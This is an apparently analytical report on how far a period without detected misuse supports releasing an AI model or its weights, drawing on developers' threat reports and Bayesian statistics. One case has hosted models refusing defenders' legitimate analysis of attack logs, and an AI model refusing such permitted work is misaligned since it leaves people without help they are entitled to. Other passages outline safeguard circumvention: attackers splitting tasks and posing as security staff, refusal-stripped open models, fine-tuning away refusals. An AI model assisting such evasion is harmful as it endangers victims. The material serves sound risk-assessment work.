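Threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have found, give some idea of how long detection takes in practice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Chinese actor who used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecoms companies, government databases and other targets. Anthropic's investigators found the actor through ad hoc threat hunting, meaning they searched without an alert from the routine systems. A six-month release stage could have started and ended during that campaign without anyone detecting the misuse.

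Other dates come from OpenAI's account of the Takaichi campaign and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives the biology case's publication date, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives the Takaichi case's.

| Case | Known activity | Developer's discovery | Publication |
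|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean hackers open accounts | 22 October 2024 | Immediate | August 2025 |
| Seller of AI-written ransomware | From January 2025 or earlier | By August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Data theft and extortion, at least 17 organisations | Mid-2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Campaign against Takaichi | From mid-October 2025 | By late November 2025 | 25 February 2026 |
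| Bird flu research from an unsupported region | Several weeks | May 2026 | 10 September 2026 |

The delays vary widely. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the North Korean accounts before they had sent any requests, because the hackers used internet addresses that other companies had already linked to them. By contrast, when a Russian-speaking programmer used Claude to write malware, samples turned up on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours, which leaves a developer very little time to act first.

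Publication took another two to ten months. This delay doesn't affect a developer's decision about its own model, but it matters to anyone outside the developer. A company that plans to release a similar model and is reassured by the lack of public reports is relying on information that is months old.

These cases probably make discovery look faster than it is. Threat reports can include only misuse that a developer has found, so the cases with the longest delays are still missing, along with those that nobody will ever find. We also can't calculate d from the reports, because they leave out the misuse that developers missed.

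The reports do show that d is below one, even on a monitored interface with a dedicated team. An independent researcher led Anthropic to a bot that helped romance scammers write messages and had more than 10,000 monthly users. Public reporting and private tips exposed North Korean users who had fraudulently taken remote jobs. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently not detected these operations before outsiders did.

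How much misuse a developer detects also depends on how hard it looks. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served military purposes. Without that review, the company would have detected less of this activity.

### Incident counts and reporting duties

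A developer could also check public databases of AI incidents. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite Stanford University's AI Index, which lists 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They call such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only for very serious events.

Anthropic alone studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That is more than twice the number of incidents of every kind that the AI Index counted worldwide in 2025. An account isn't the same as an incident, and many of these users may have done no damage, but the comparison suggests that incident counts miss a lot of misuse.

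The counts don't measure misuse. The harms that Williams and Scurrell discuss include a $25 million fraud that used faked video of colleagues, but also a malfunction in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. The rise from 149 to 362 could reflect more harm, more users or more journalists covering the subject. As before, we can see only the product of λ and d.

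The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident counts as serious if it leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

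California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists as enacted on 29 September 2025, sets a higher threshold for reporting misuse. Developers must report actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The extortion of 17 organisations and any attack that the developer stopped in time would probably fall below that threshold. A developer could therefore see many warning signs during a stage, report none of them and still comply fully.

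The reporting deadline does little to prevent delay either. Large developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that discovers an attack after nine months can report it nine and a half months after it happened and still be on time.

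The bill that the California Legislature passed also lets members of the public report incidents. This could help with the last of the four links, since a victim or a security researcher can tell the state without knowing whom to contact at the company. The law also exempts the reports from California's Public Records Act. There are good reasons for this, such as not teaching attackers how to repeat an incident, but it means that outsiders can't conclude from a lack of published reports that no incidents happened.

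### Are severe attacks too conspicuous to miss?

One could object that these points apply to scams and propaganda, but that nobody would overlook an attack that killed thousands of people or blacked out a country. On this view, d is close to one for severe misuse, so if none is detected, we can conclude that none happened.

Severe attacks do attract far more attention than scams, and governments would work hard to find out how the attackers did it. But even perfect detection (d = 1) would only bring the power in the running example back up to 22%.

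It's also doubtful that d would be close to one, because obvious damage establishes at most the first link. One of Anthropic's cases involved a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release would be difficult to distinguish from a natural outbreak, since mosquitoes already spread the virus. People might therefore notice the epidemic without recognizing it as an attack.

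A model's part in an attack may go unnoticed even when the attack is obvious. The hackers behind the September 2025 espionage campaign split their work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude they worked for security firms. Their victims would have found signs of a break-in carried out largely with standard open-source tools, but nothing that pointed to a particular model. Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity. An attacker who needs the model for only a few questions leaves the developer much less activity to notice.

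Preparation is even harder to recognise. The researcher in the bird flu case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting the virus to mammals. Anthropic doesn't claim that this person, or any of the scientists in its biology cases, intended harm, and such work can help to spot a dangerous strain early. In two other cases involving toxins, the company's biological safety filter left the work "largely unimpeded" because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic also cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons while most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If people inside a weapons programme can't tell what their work is for, a developer who reads their chats often won't be able to tell either.

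After a major attack, investigators could seize computers, question suspects and ask developers to search their logs. If the attackers had used a monitored interface, this might well establish the model's role, but probably not within weeks, so the answer could still come after the release decision. If they had run downloaded weights on their own hardware, the developer would have no logs to search, and investigators would have to find the right machine before anyone wiped it.

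## Does a quiet early stage predict what happens in the next one?

The limits calculated so far apply only to the stage whose data they were based on. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know the misuse rate after publication, when other people can use the model in other ways. The transfer factor k is the misuse rate in the next stage divided by the rate in the current one. If a model leads to one severe event a year while it is available only through an interface and ten a year once its weights are public, k is 10.

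### From one stage to the next

By the rule of three, a quiet interval limits the current rate to about 3/(dT). The limit for the next stage is k times as high:

limit for the next stage = k × 3/(dT)

In the running example, the limit for the current stage is 12 severe events a year. If k is 10, detecting no misuse in this stage is compatible with 120 a year in the next stage.

| Transfer factor k | Limit for the next stage after six quiet months | Quiet time needed to bring that limit down to one event a year |
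|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 a year | 3 years |
| 1 | 12 a year | 6 years |
| 10 | 120 a year | 60 years |
| 100 | 1,200 a year | 600 years |

The dangerous model in the example would stay far below these limits. With k = 10, it would lead to five severe events per year after release.

A quiet interval provides no evidence about k, because k depends on a stage that hasn't started. Two developers can have identical clean records even if k is 1 for one of them and 100 for the other. Each has to estimate k from other evidence, and if the estimate is a guess, the limit for the next stage no longer holds with 95% confidence.

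A prediction can go wrong in two ways. The stages may not be comparable, for example because different people have access. Or the rate may change over time even though access stays the same. The limit assumes a constant rate, so in that case it may be wrong for the current stage too.

### Different users and weaker safeguards

Developers vet their partners to keep attackers out. If only forty security teams can use a model, the developer should expect to detect no misuse, however dangerous the model would be in the hands of criminals. The rate of misuse may well stay near zero throughout such a stage, but it does not predict the rate in the next one.

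Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers in more detail, by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer could use such a list to state which attackers a stage has covered. Even a public interface may have attracted many impatient amateurs but no well-funded group able to spend a year on an attack.

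The comparison also fails when safeguards are removed. Misuse during an interface stage occurs with the model's filters and account bans in place. If these stop nine out of ten attempts, the same attackers making the same number of attempts would succeed ten times as often without them, so k would be 10. If the open release also brought in three times as many attackers, k would be 30.

People remove safeguards from published models and share the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss without its guardrails have appeared since its release. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face and found that other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and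 classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. It did not classify the other 75% that way, so removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself mean that someone plans to cause harm.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. A developer that has published a small model without trouble may therefore underestimate how much dangerous capability the safeguards on a larger one are suppressing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so publishing weights could even increase misuse of models that stay closed.

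### When the early model lacks the ability

Some developers release a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If the small model can't do what a particular harm requires, it will cause none of that harm, whether or not the larger model is dangerous. The first stage then has no statistical power, so finding no misuse is not evidence that the larger model is safe or dangerous in that respect. We also can't calculate k, because that would mean dividing by zero. The constant-rate assumption holds in this case, but it doesn't help because the two stages aren't comparable.

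A smaller model that can occasionally do the harm isn't much more informative. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, and a small model succeeds at each step 50% of the time. It completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. A larger model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes it in 35% of attempts. With the same number of attempts, k is about 350.

AI models' hacking ability recently made a jump of this kind. In August 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss and its stronger closed model o3 in simulated computer networks, and neither could complete an attack without hints. As Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits without human guidance. The tests were different, but a year without detected misuse of a model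 like gpt-oss or o3 would have been a poor reason to publish one like Mythos Preview.

### Time to learn

The time attackers need to prepare also affects k, because it can make the misuse rate rise over time, contrary to the constant-rate assumption. Suppose the rate starts at zero and rises steadily for a year. The second six months would then have three times as many events as the first six, so k would be 3 even if the developer changed nothing.

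Anthropic's study of accounts it banned for cyber misuse suggests the rate isn't constant in practice. Anthropic classed 33% of these actors as medium or high risk in the first half of the study period and 56% in the second. Better detection of serious attackers could explain some of the increase, but the growth was concentrated in the most harmful activities.

A new tool can raise the rate of misuse long after a model's release. ARTEX, which its developer published in July 2026 for security testing, directs AI agents through a whole break-in, from finding a target's weak points to copying its data. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, two to three months after ARTEX was published, and that investigators found ARTEX files on the attackers'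 servers. The developer then stopped publishing new versions, according to *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026), but this doesn't affect copies that people already have.

ARTEX has no model of its own and runs on whichever one the user connects. In these attacks it ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and the attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about a month. The attacks exposed customers' data but fell well short of severe misuse. Z.ai's two-week partner stage in August could not have revealed this kind of use, because it was too short and only vetted partners had access.

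Further training can also make a published model more capable. Because an open release never ends, k has no final value. It covers whatever people build for the model, whether in the first month or two years later. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to frameworks of autonomous agents, so the models already available for download are probably becoming more useful to them. These changes break the constant-rate assumption within the open stage and make any comparison with an earlier stage out of date.

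### Reasons to wait

An attacker who expects the weights to become public may prefer to wait for a copy that nobody can monitor. Waiting undermines the comparison between stages because the planned release itself helps to produce the quiet interval. If a developer announces that the weights will follow in two weeks, an attacker loses almost nothing by waiting. Waiting is riskier if the developer hasn't decided whether to publish the weights, since they may never be released.

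It is hard to tell how many attackers wait. Vehent points out that closing accounts works only while attackers choose to be customers, and cites a case in which a group linked to China ran open models inside cloud systems it had broken into. But the bank attacks are weaker evidence than Vehent suggests, because the attacker chose a model with open weights but apparently didn't run it privately. The security firm CrowdStrike, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller.

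Many attackers use hosted models rather than wait for a later release stage. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed logs from attackers' own machines and found that the attackers were using hosted services such as Claude Code and Gemini. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having an independent model, relied on commercial ones.

Logs only capture people who have already tried to misuse the model, so they miss anyone waiting for a later stage. Patient, well-funded groups can wait most easily, and they may also be the most capable of severe misuse. Evidence about impatient criminals therefore isn't enough to predict what will happen in the next stage.

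### What happened with image and video models

The clearest record of misuse after an open release comes from image generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two from 2022. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 through a closed interface that filtered both requests and images. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone successfully used it at scale to make fake intimate images of particular people. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had a filter that users could easily switch off. Within months, communities had formed around making such images. Anyone who had used DALL-E 2's record to predict misuse of Stable Diffusion would have been badly wrong.

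The misuse also changed. At first it mostly targeted celebrities, but then other people built tools that needed only a few photos of a person, so anyone with pictures online could become a victim. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover several kinds of child exploitation and various AI tools, and some of the increase may come from better reporting. Even so, the first few months after August 2022 would have been a poor guide to later misuse.

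The two generators differed in their training data as well as in whether their weights were open. OpenAI had filtered sexual content out of DALL-E 2's training data. In November 2022 Stability AI did the same for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but published the weights. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where users share image models and pictures, for explicit content. They got 128 results for the 2.x versions, more than 179,000 for the 1.x versions, and at least 300,000 for SDXL, a later model that Stability AI appears to have trained on explicit content again. Users' tastes and changes in the models' design may explain part of the gap, but it is so large that filtering probably mattered a great deal, and an open release therefore doesn't have to mean a high k.

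Video models vary in the same way. Of the ten open model families in the study, Mochi 1 accounted for about 14% of the ordinary models found on Civitai and a related archive, but less than 1% of the explicit ones. A developer therefore can't simply use the k from another developer's release. None of the ten developers' technical reports mentions a staged release, so these models have no earlier stages from which to calculate k.

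The rate of misuse can also jump while a model stays closed. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that explicit use of Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted generator, was low compared with the most misused open models. Weeks later, people were using Grok's image-editing feature to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, at a peak of 7,751 an hour.

All of this misuse is frequent and needs little more than a computer. Biological attacks also need materials and laboratory skill, so their rate might rise more slowly after an open release, or hardly at all.

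### Testing the model that attackers would have

A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing, before release, the kind of model attackers could make from the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

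In biology, the training helped considerably. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On outside tests, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, then a leading open model. The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

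The extra training made little difference in hacking. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not on a live system without being noticed.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level. This finding is much better evidence for a release decision than a quiet interval. If a model gives an attacker little help even with extra training and no safeguards, the misuse rate after release should be low, and the developer doesn't need to estimate k from the earlier stage.

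Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple. An attacker with something like ARTEX might therefore get more out of the model. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 working days. METR's review also left out actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for the High level in biology and chemistry but didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came.

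Thinking Machines ran similar tests on Inkling with its refusals removed. The altered versions of Inkling and of the smaller Inkling-Small gave no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing open models did. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Its account includes neither scores nor the imagined attacker's budget, so it is harder to judge than OpenAI's.

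Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Krueger is right that passing these tests doesn't prove a system is safe, but a model that fails at every realistic attack by a wide margin gives a developer more reassurance than one that narrowly stays below a threshold.

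### When an open release adds little risk

Still, k need not be large. If attackers can already download a comparable model, they have little reason to wait for the new one, and removing its safeguards gives them nothing they lack. Some may switch to it, so misuse of the new model could rise. But k may be close to 1 if we count misuse of all comparable models together, which is what matters to potential victims. Both fine-tuning studies support this argument for their own models. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before its extra training. They hadn't given the rival models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

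Supporters of open release can also point out that open models have existed for years without a catastrophe. This record is weak evidence of safety for a new model of similar ability. It comes from the open stage itself, with its real users and without reliable safeguards, so for such a model it avoids most of the problems with k. But even if nobody had used gpt-oss for severe misuse in the 16 months since its release, and detection were perfect, the upper limit on the rate would still be above two events a year. For a much more capable model, the record provides very little evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore goes a little too far in saying that the absence of a catastrophe "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

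Comparing each release only with existing models can also hide risk that builds up over many releases. If every new model raises the total misuse rate by 10%, each release looks harmless, but ten of them multiply the rate by 2.6. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

Better defences can bring k below 1, and open weights sometimes help the defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. According to Commey, the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attacker with leading hosted models. Those models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model they ran themselves. Commey adds that this doesn't show that releasing weights would have prevented the break-in.

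How much defences lower k depends on what defenders do before the release. Suppose that publishing a model's weights gives ten times as many attackers access to it, and that their success depends on the number of security holes still open. If software vendors have already closed 95% of the holes that the model can find, k is 0.5. If they have closed only half, k is 5.

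## How far should a quiet interval change one's belief that a model is dangerous?

An upper limit shows which misuse rates are consistent with a quiet interval. A developer also needs to know how likely its model is to be dangerous. That depends partly on how likely it seemed before the stage began, so two developers can reasonably hold different beliefs after identical quiet intervals. But if they agree on the misuse rate of a dangerous model and on the detection probability, they should also agree on how strong the evidence from the interval is.

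### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is simplest in odds. If a developer thinks there is a 10% probability that its model is dangerous, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, then takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

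As before, a dangerous model produces a quiet interval with probability e^(−dλT). A safe model in the running example always produces one, so the likelihood ratio is:

e^(−dλT) / 1 = e^(−0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = e^(−0.125) ≈ 0.88

Six quiet months lower the odds that the model is dangerous from 0.111 to 0.098, or from a probability of 10% to 8.9%. Lowering the probability to 1% would take 9.6 quiet years.

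The same formula gives a very different result for frequent misuse. In the earlier spam example, the developer should expect five detections in six months. If it detects none, the likelihood ratio is e^(−5), or about 0.0067.

| Probability of danger before the stage | After six quiet months, severe misuse | After six quiet months, spam |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88% | 0.007% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 0.07% |
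| 50% | 47% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 89% | 6% |

Someone who was 90% sure that a model would attract spammers should mostly give up that belief after six months without any, but someone equally sure that it would lead to severe misuse has almost no reason to change their mind.

If a second stage under the same conditions is also quiet, the developer can multiply the two ratios to get 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77. But it can count each quiet month only once. If it arrived at 10% partly because similar models had been available for two years without an attack, it has already counted those two years.

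### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Critics of this reasoning can quote the popular slogan "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it to answer doubters when no weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

If a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to produce a detected event, it must be less likely to produce a quiet interval, because the two probabilities add up to one for each model. A quiet interval is therefore always at least slight evidence of safety, provided that events were possible and the developer could have detected them.

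How much a quiet interval should change one's belief depends on the stage's statistical power. If a safe model never produces a detection, the likelihood ratio of a quiet interval is one minus the power. The ratio is 0.88 in the running example, where the power is 12%, and 0.007 in the spam example, where the power is 99.3%. Similarly, whether Rumsfeld's answer was good depends on how likely the searchers were to find weapons if there were any.

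Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence when the power to detect is zero. A fisherman whose net has four-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from never catching one. Likewise, a developer learns nothing about severe misuse from a stage in which the model was too weak to help with it or nobody could have noticed it.

A detection can change one's belief much more than a quiet interval does, as an example from fossils shows. Suppose biologists have a 1% chance of finding an intermediate fossil between two species if the species share an ancestor, and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Finding one multiplies the odds of a shared ancestor by ten. Not finding one multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, which is evidence against a shared ancestor but weak enough to ignore.

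In the running example, the developer has about a 1.2% chance of detecting an event and becoming certain that the model is dangerous. If it detects nothing, its estimate that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to 8.9%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out, so nobody can expect in advance that a stage will make the model look safer on average.

The slogan is also more reasonable when nobody knows λ or d well enough to calculate the power. If there is a 50% chance that the developer's monitors cannot detect a whole category of misuse, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.5, and a 10% probability of danger cannot fall below 5.3%, however long the quiet interval lasts.

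### When the misuse rate is unknown

The running example allows only two rates, 0.5 severe events a year or none. A developer that is less sure can spread its belief over all possible rates, for example with a gamma distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) gives the usual interpretation, which is that the prior belief counts as much as having seen a events in b years. The average rate is a/b.

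The gamma distribution gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). A quiet interval multiplies that weight by e^(−dTλ), the probability of detecting nothing at that rate. The exponents add up, so the result is another gamma distribution, with b + dT in place of b:

average rate before: a/b

average rate after a quiet interval: a/(b + dT)

The stage adds dT years of experience without an event. Suppose the developer's prior belief is equivalent to having seen half an event in ten years (a = 0.5, b = 10), which gives an average rate of 0.05 a year. The six-month stage adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 years, so b rises to 10.25 and the average rate falls to 0.0488. This is a 2.4% drop, and it would be the same for any value of a. To halve the average rate, the developer would need 20 quiet years with the same monitoring.

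A 10% chance of 0.5 events a year also gives an average rate of 0.05, but in that case the quiet interval lowers the average by 11%. The results differ because a quiet interval mainly reduces the probability of high rates, and the gamma distribution already gives rates above 0.5 a probability of less than 0.2%.

The choice of b, the prior's weight in years, matters much more than the stage does. If b were one instead of ten, the same quiet interval would lower the average rate by 20%.

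In some industries, b comes from real experience. Training slides from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, estimate how often a nuclear plant loses power from the grid. The estimate starts from an industry-wide prior of 1.58 events in 43.96 years, or about one every 28 years. Adding one plant's record of one event in 9.2 years raises it to one every 21 years. If the plant had gone those 9.2 years without an event, the estimate would have fallen to one every 34 years.

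AI developers have no comparable record of severe misuse. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes estimating risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the conditions that would lead to an event, with a probability distribution for each. Building these networks doesn't require a history of catastrophes, and experts have to spell out what would need to be true for a catastrophe to occur. This could give a developer a reasoned prior. But the inputs are still expert judgements, and a developer could easily overstate how many years of experience they are equivalent to.

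### Laplace's rule of succession

A developer that doesn't trust its own judgement might look for a formula that doesn't require it. The oldest such formula is Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century. If an event has happened y times in n trials, the rule puts its probability in the next trial at (y + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/(n + 2) if the event has never happened. The rule assumes that every probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial, which has the same effect as having already seen one trial with the event and one without.

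For a release stage, the answer depends on how the developer divides the stage into trials. If the whole six-month stage counts as one quiet trial, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of a detected event in the next six months. If each month is a trial, the chance is 46%. As the trials get shorter, it approaches 50%, the same chance that Littlewood and Strigini found for software that has run without failing.

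A developer that saw even odds of a severe attack in the next six months would not have opened the first stage. Laplace used the rule of succession to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, but he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what makes it rise. The rule is meant for people who know only that an event can happen and can fail to happen, and a developer knows much more than that about its model.

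Treating all values as equally likely also builds in an assumption. R. A. Fisher objected in 1956 that a uniform prior on a different scale leads to a different result, as the statistician Agresti recounts in seminar slides on the history of these methods. For example, a developer trying to express ignorance could treat all misuse rates as equally likely, or all average waiting times between attacks, but these are different beliefs.

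### Why "uninformative" priors disagree

Statisticians have proposed several priors that are meant to have little influence on the conclusion. The choice among them hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, shows that it determines almost all of the conclusion when no events have been observed.

The table applies some of these priors to the running example, in which the stage counts as 0.25 years of fully observed time. The last row uses the prior that is equivalent to observing half an event in ten years.

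| Prior | a | b | Average severe events per year after the stage | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 7.7 |
| Kerman's "neutral" prior | 1/3 | 0 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Half an event in ten years | 1/2 | 10 | 0.049 | 0.19 |

As a gets closer to zero with b at zero, both results shrink towards zero. A developer could therefore get almost any reassuring number it wanted from a prior that some textbook describes as uninformative. Experts disagree on which prior to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior among these candidates, while Kerman proposes the neutral one. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and concluded that Bayesian methods are necessary, but those methods still require choosing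 a prior.

Winkler and colleagues recommend including prior knowledge in the estimate. In one example, an established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. But suppose doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and were 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%. With that prior, the upper limit after the same 167 patients is 0.11%.

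Kerman found that this way of choosing a prior may not determine how strong the prior is. In a similar example, two priors had the same average and the same 95% point, but one carried as much weight as data from about 29 patients and the other as much as data from about 157. A developer should therefore state directly how much experience its prior is equivalent to.

### How cautious limits can mislead

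Skipping the prior and using the 95% upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire. It would have done so in the case that got Winkler and colleagues interested in the question. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her family needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder, which depended on how often the test gave false positives.

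Nobody had seen a false positive yet, so the rule of three put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000. Using that limit gave Casey a less than 2% chance of having the disorder. The researchers estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, based on the test and expert advice, which gave her a 5.3% chance. The upper limit was a cautious figure for the test, but it made the disorder look about a third as likely.

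A developer could make the same mistake with its monitors. Suppose a monitor for biological misuse has never raised a false alarm, and then raises its first alarm. If the developer uses the upper limit for the false-alarm rate, the alarm will be easier to dismiss. Winkler and colleagues therefore advise people to use the whole distribution of possible rates, and to be candid about what they know at every step instead of building in caution.

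In a published exchange about the paper, the statistician Wesley Eddings suggested reporting how well each possible rate fits the data, which requires no prior. Winkler agreed that this was useful but said that people usually have to make a decision, so researchers should also commit to a prior and show how other reasonable priors would change the result. A developer could publish the likelihood ratio of 0.88, so that readers can apply it to their own beliefs, and also state and explain its own prior of 10%.

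### What a clean safety test can establish

Kaur applies the same reasoning to safety tests in which testers send a model n harmful requests and get no harmful answers. The test compares two possible harm rates, a higher one, p, and a lower one, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is:

((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

To decide whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of requests, testers need 138 clean answers to halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 to cut them to a tenth. The earlier figure of 299 meets a different standard, a less than 5% chance of clearing a model with the 1% rate. AdvBench's 520 requests are enough for all three. The picture changes quickly for rarer harms:

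| Higher harm rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean answers | A 10% probability of the higher rate falls to | Clean answers needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.8% | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 7.9% | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 9.8% | 13,862 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 9.98% | 138,629 |

If testers can afford at most N requests and want a likelihood ratio of τ (tau) or lower, they can only achieve it for harm rates above a minimum:

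p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 requests, r = 0.5 and a target of halving the odds, the minimum rate is about 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, even a clean result on all 100,000 requests would not halve the odds, however varied the requests are. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical risk lies below the minimum, because nobody has measured those rates well. If one does, a developer needs another kind of evidence.

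The result assumes that the trials are roughly independent, but test requests often aren't, because testers write many variations on the same idea. With 25 variations per idea and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 requests provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. That is enough to halve the odds at a 1% harm rate, but not to meet the 299 standard.

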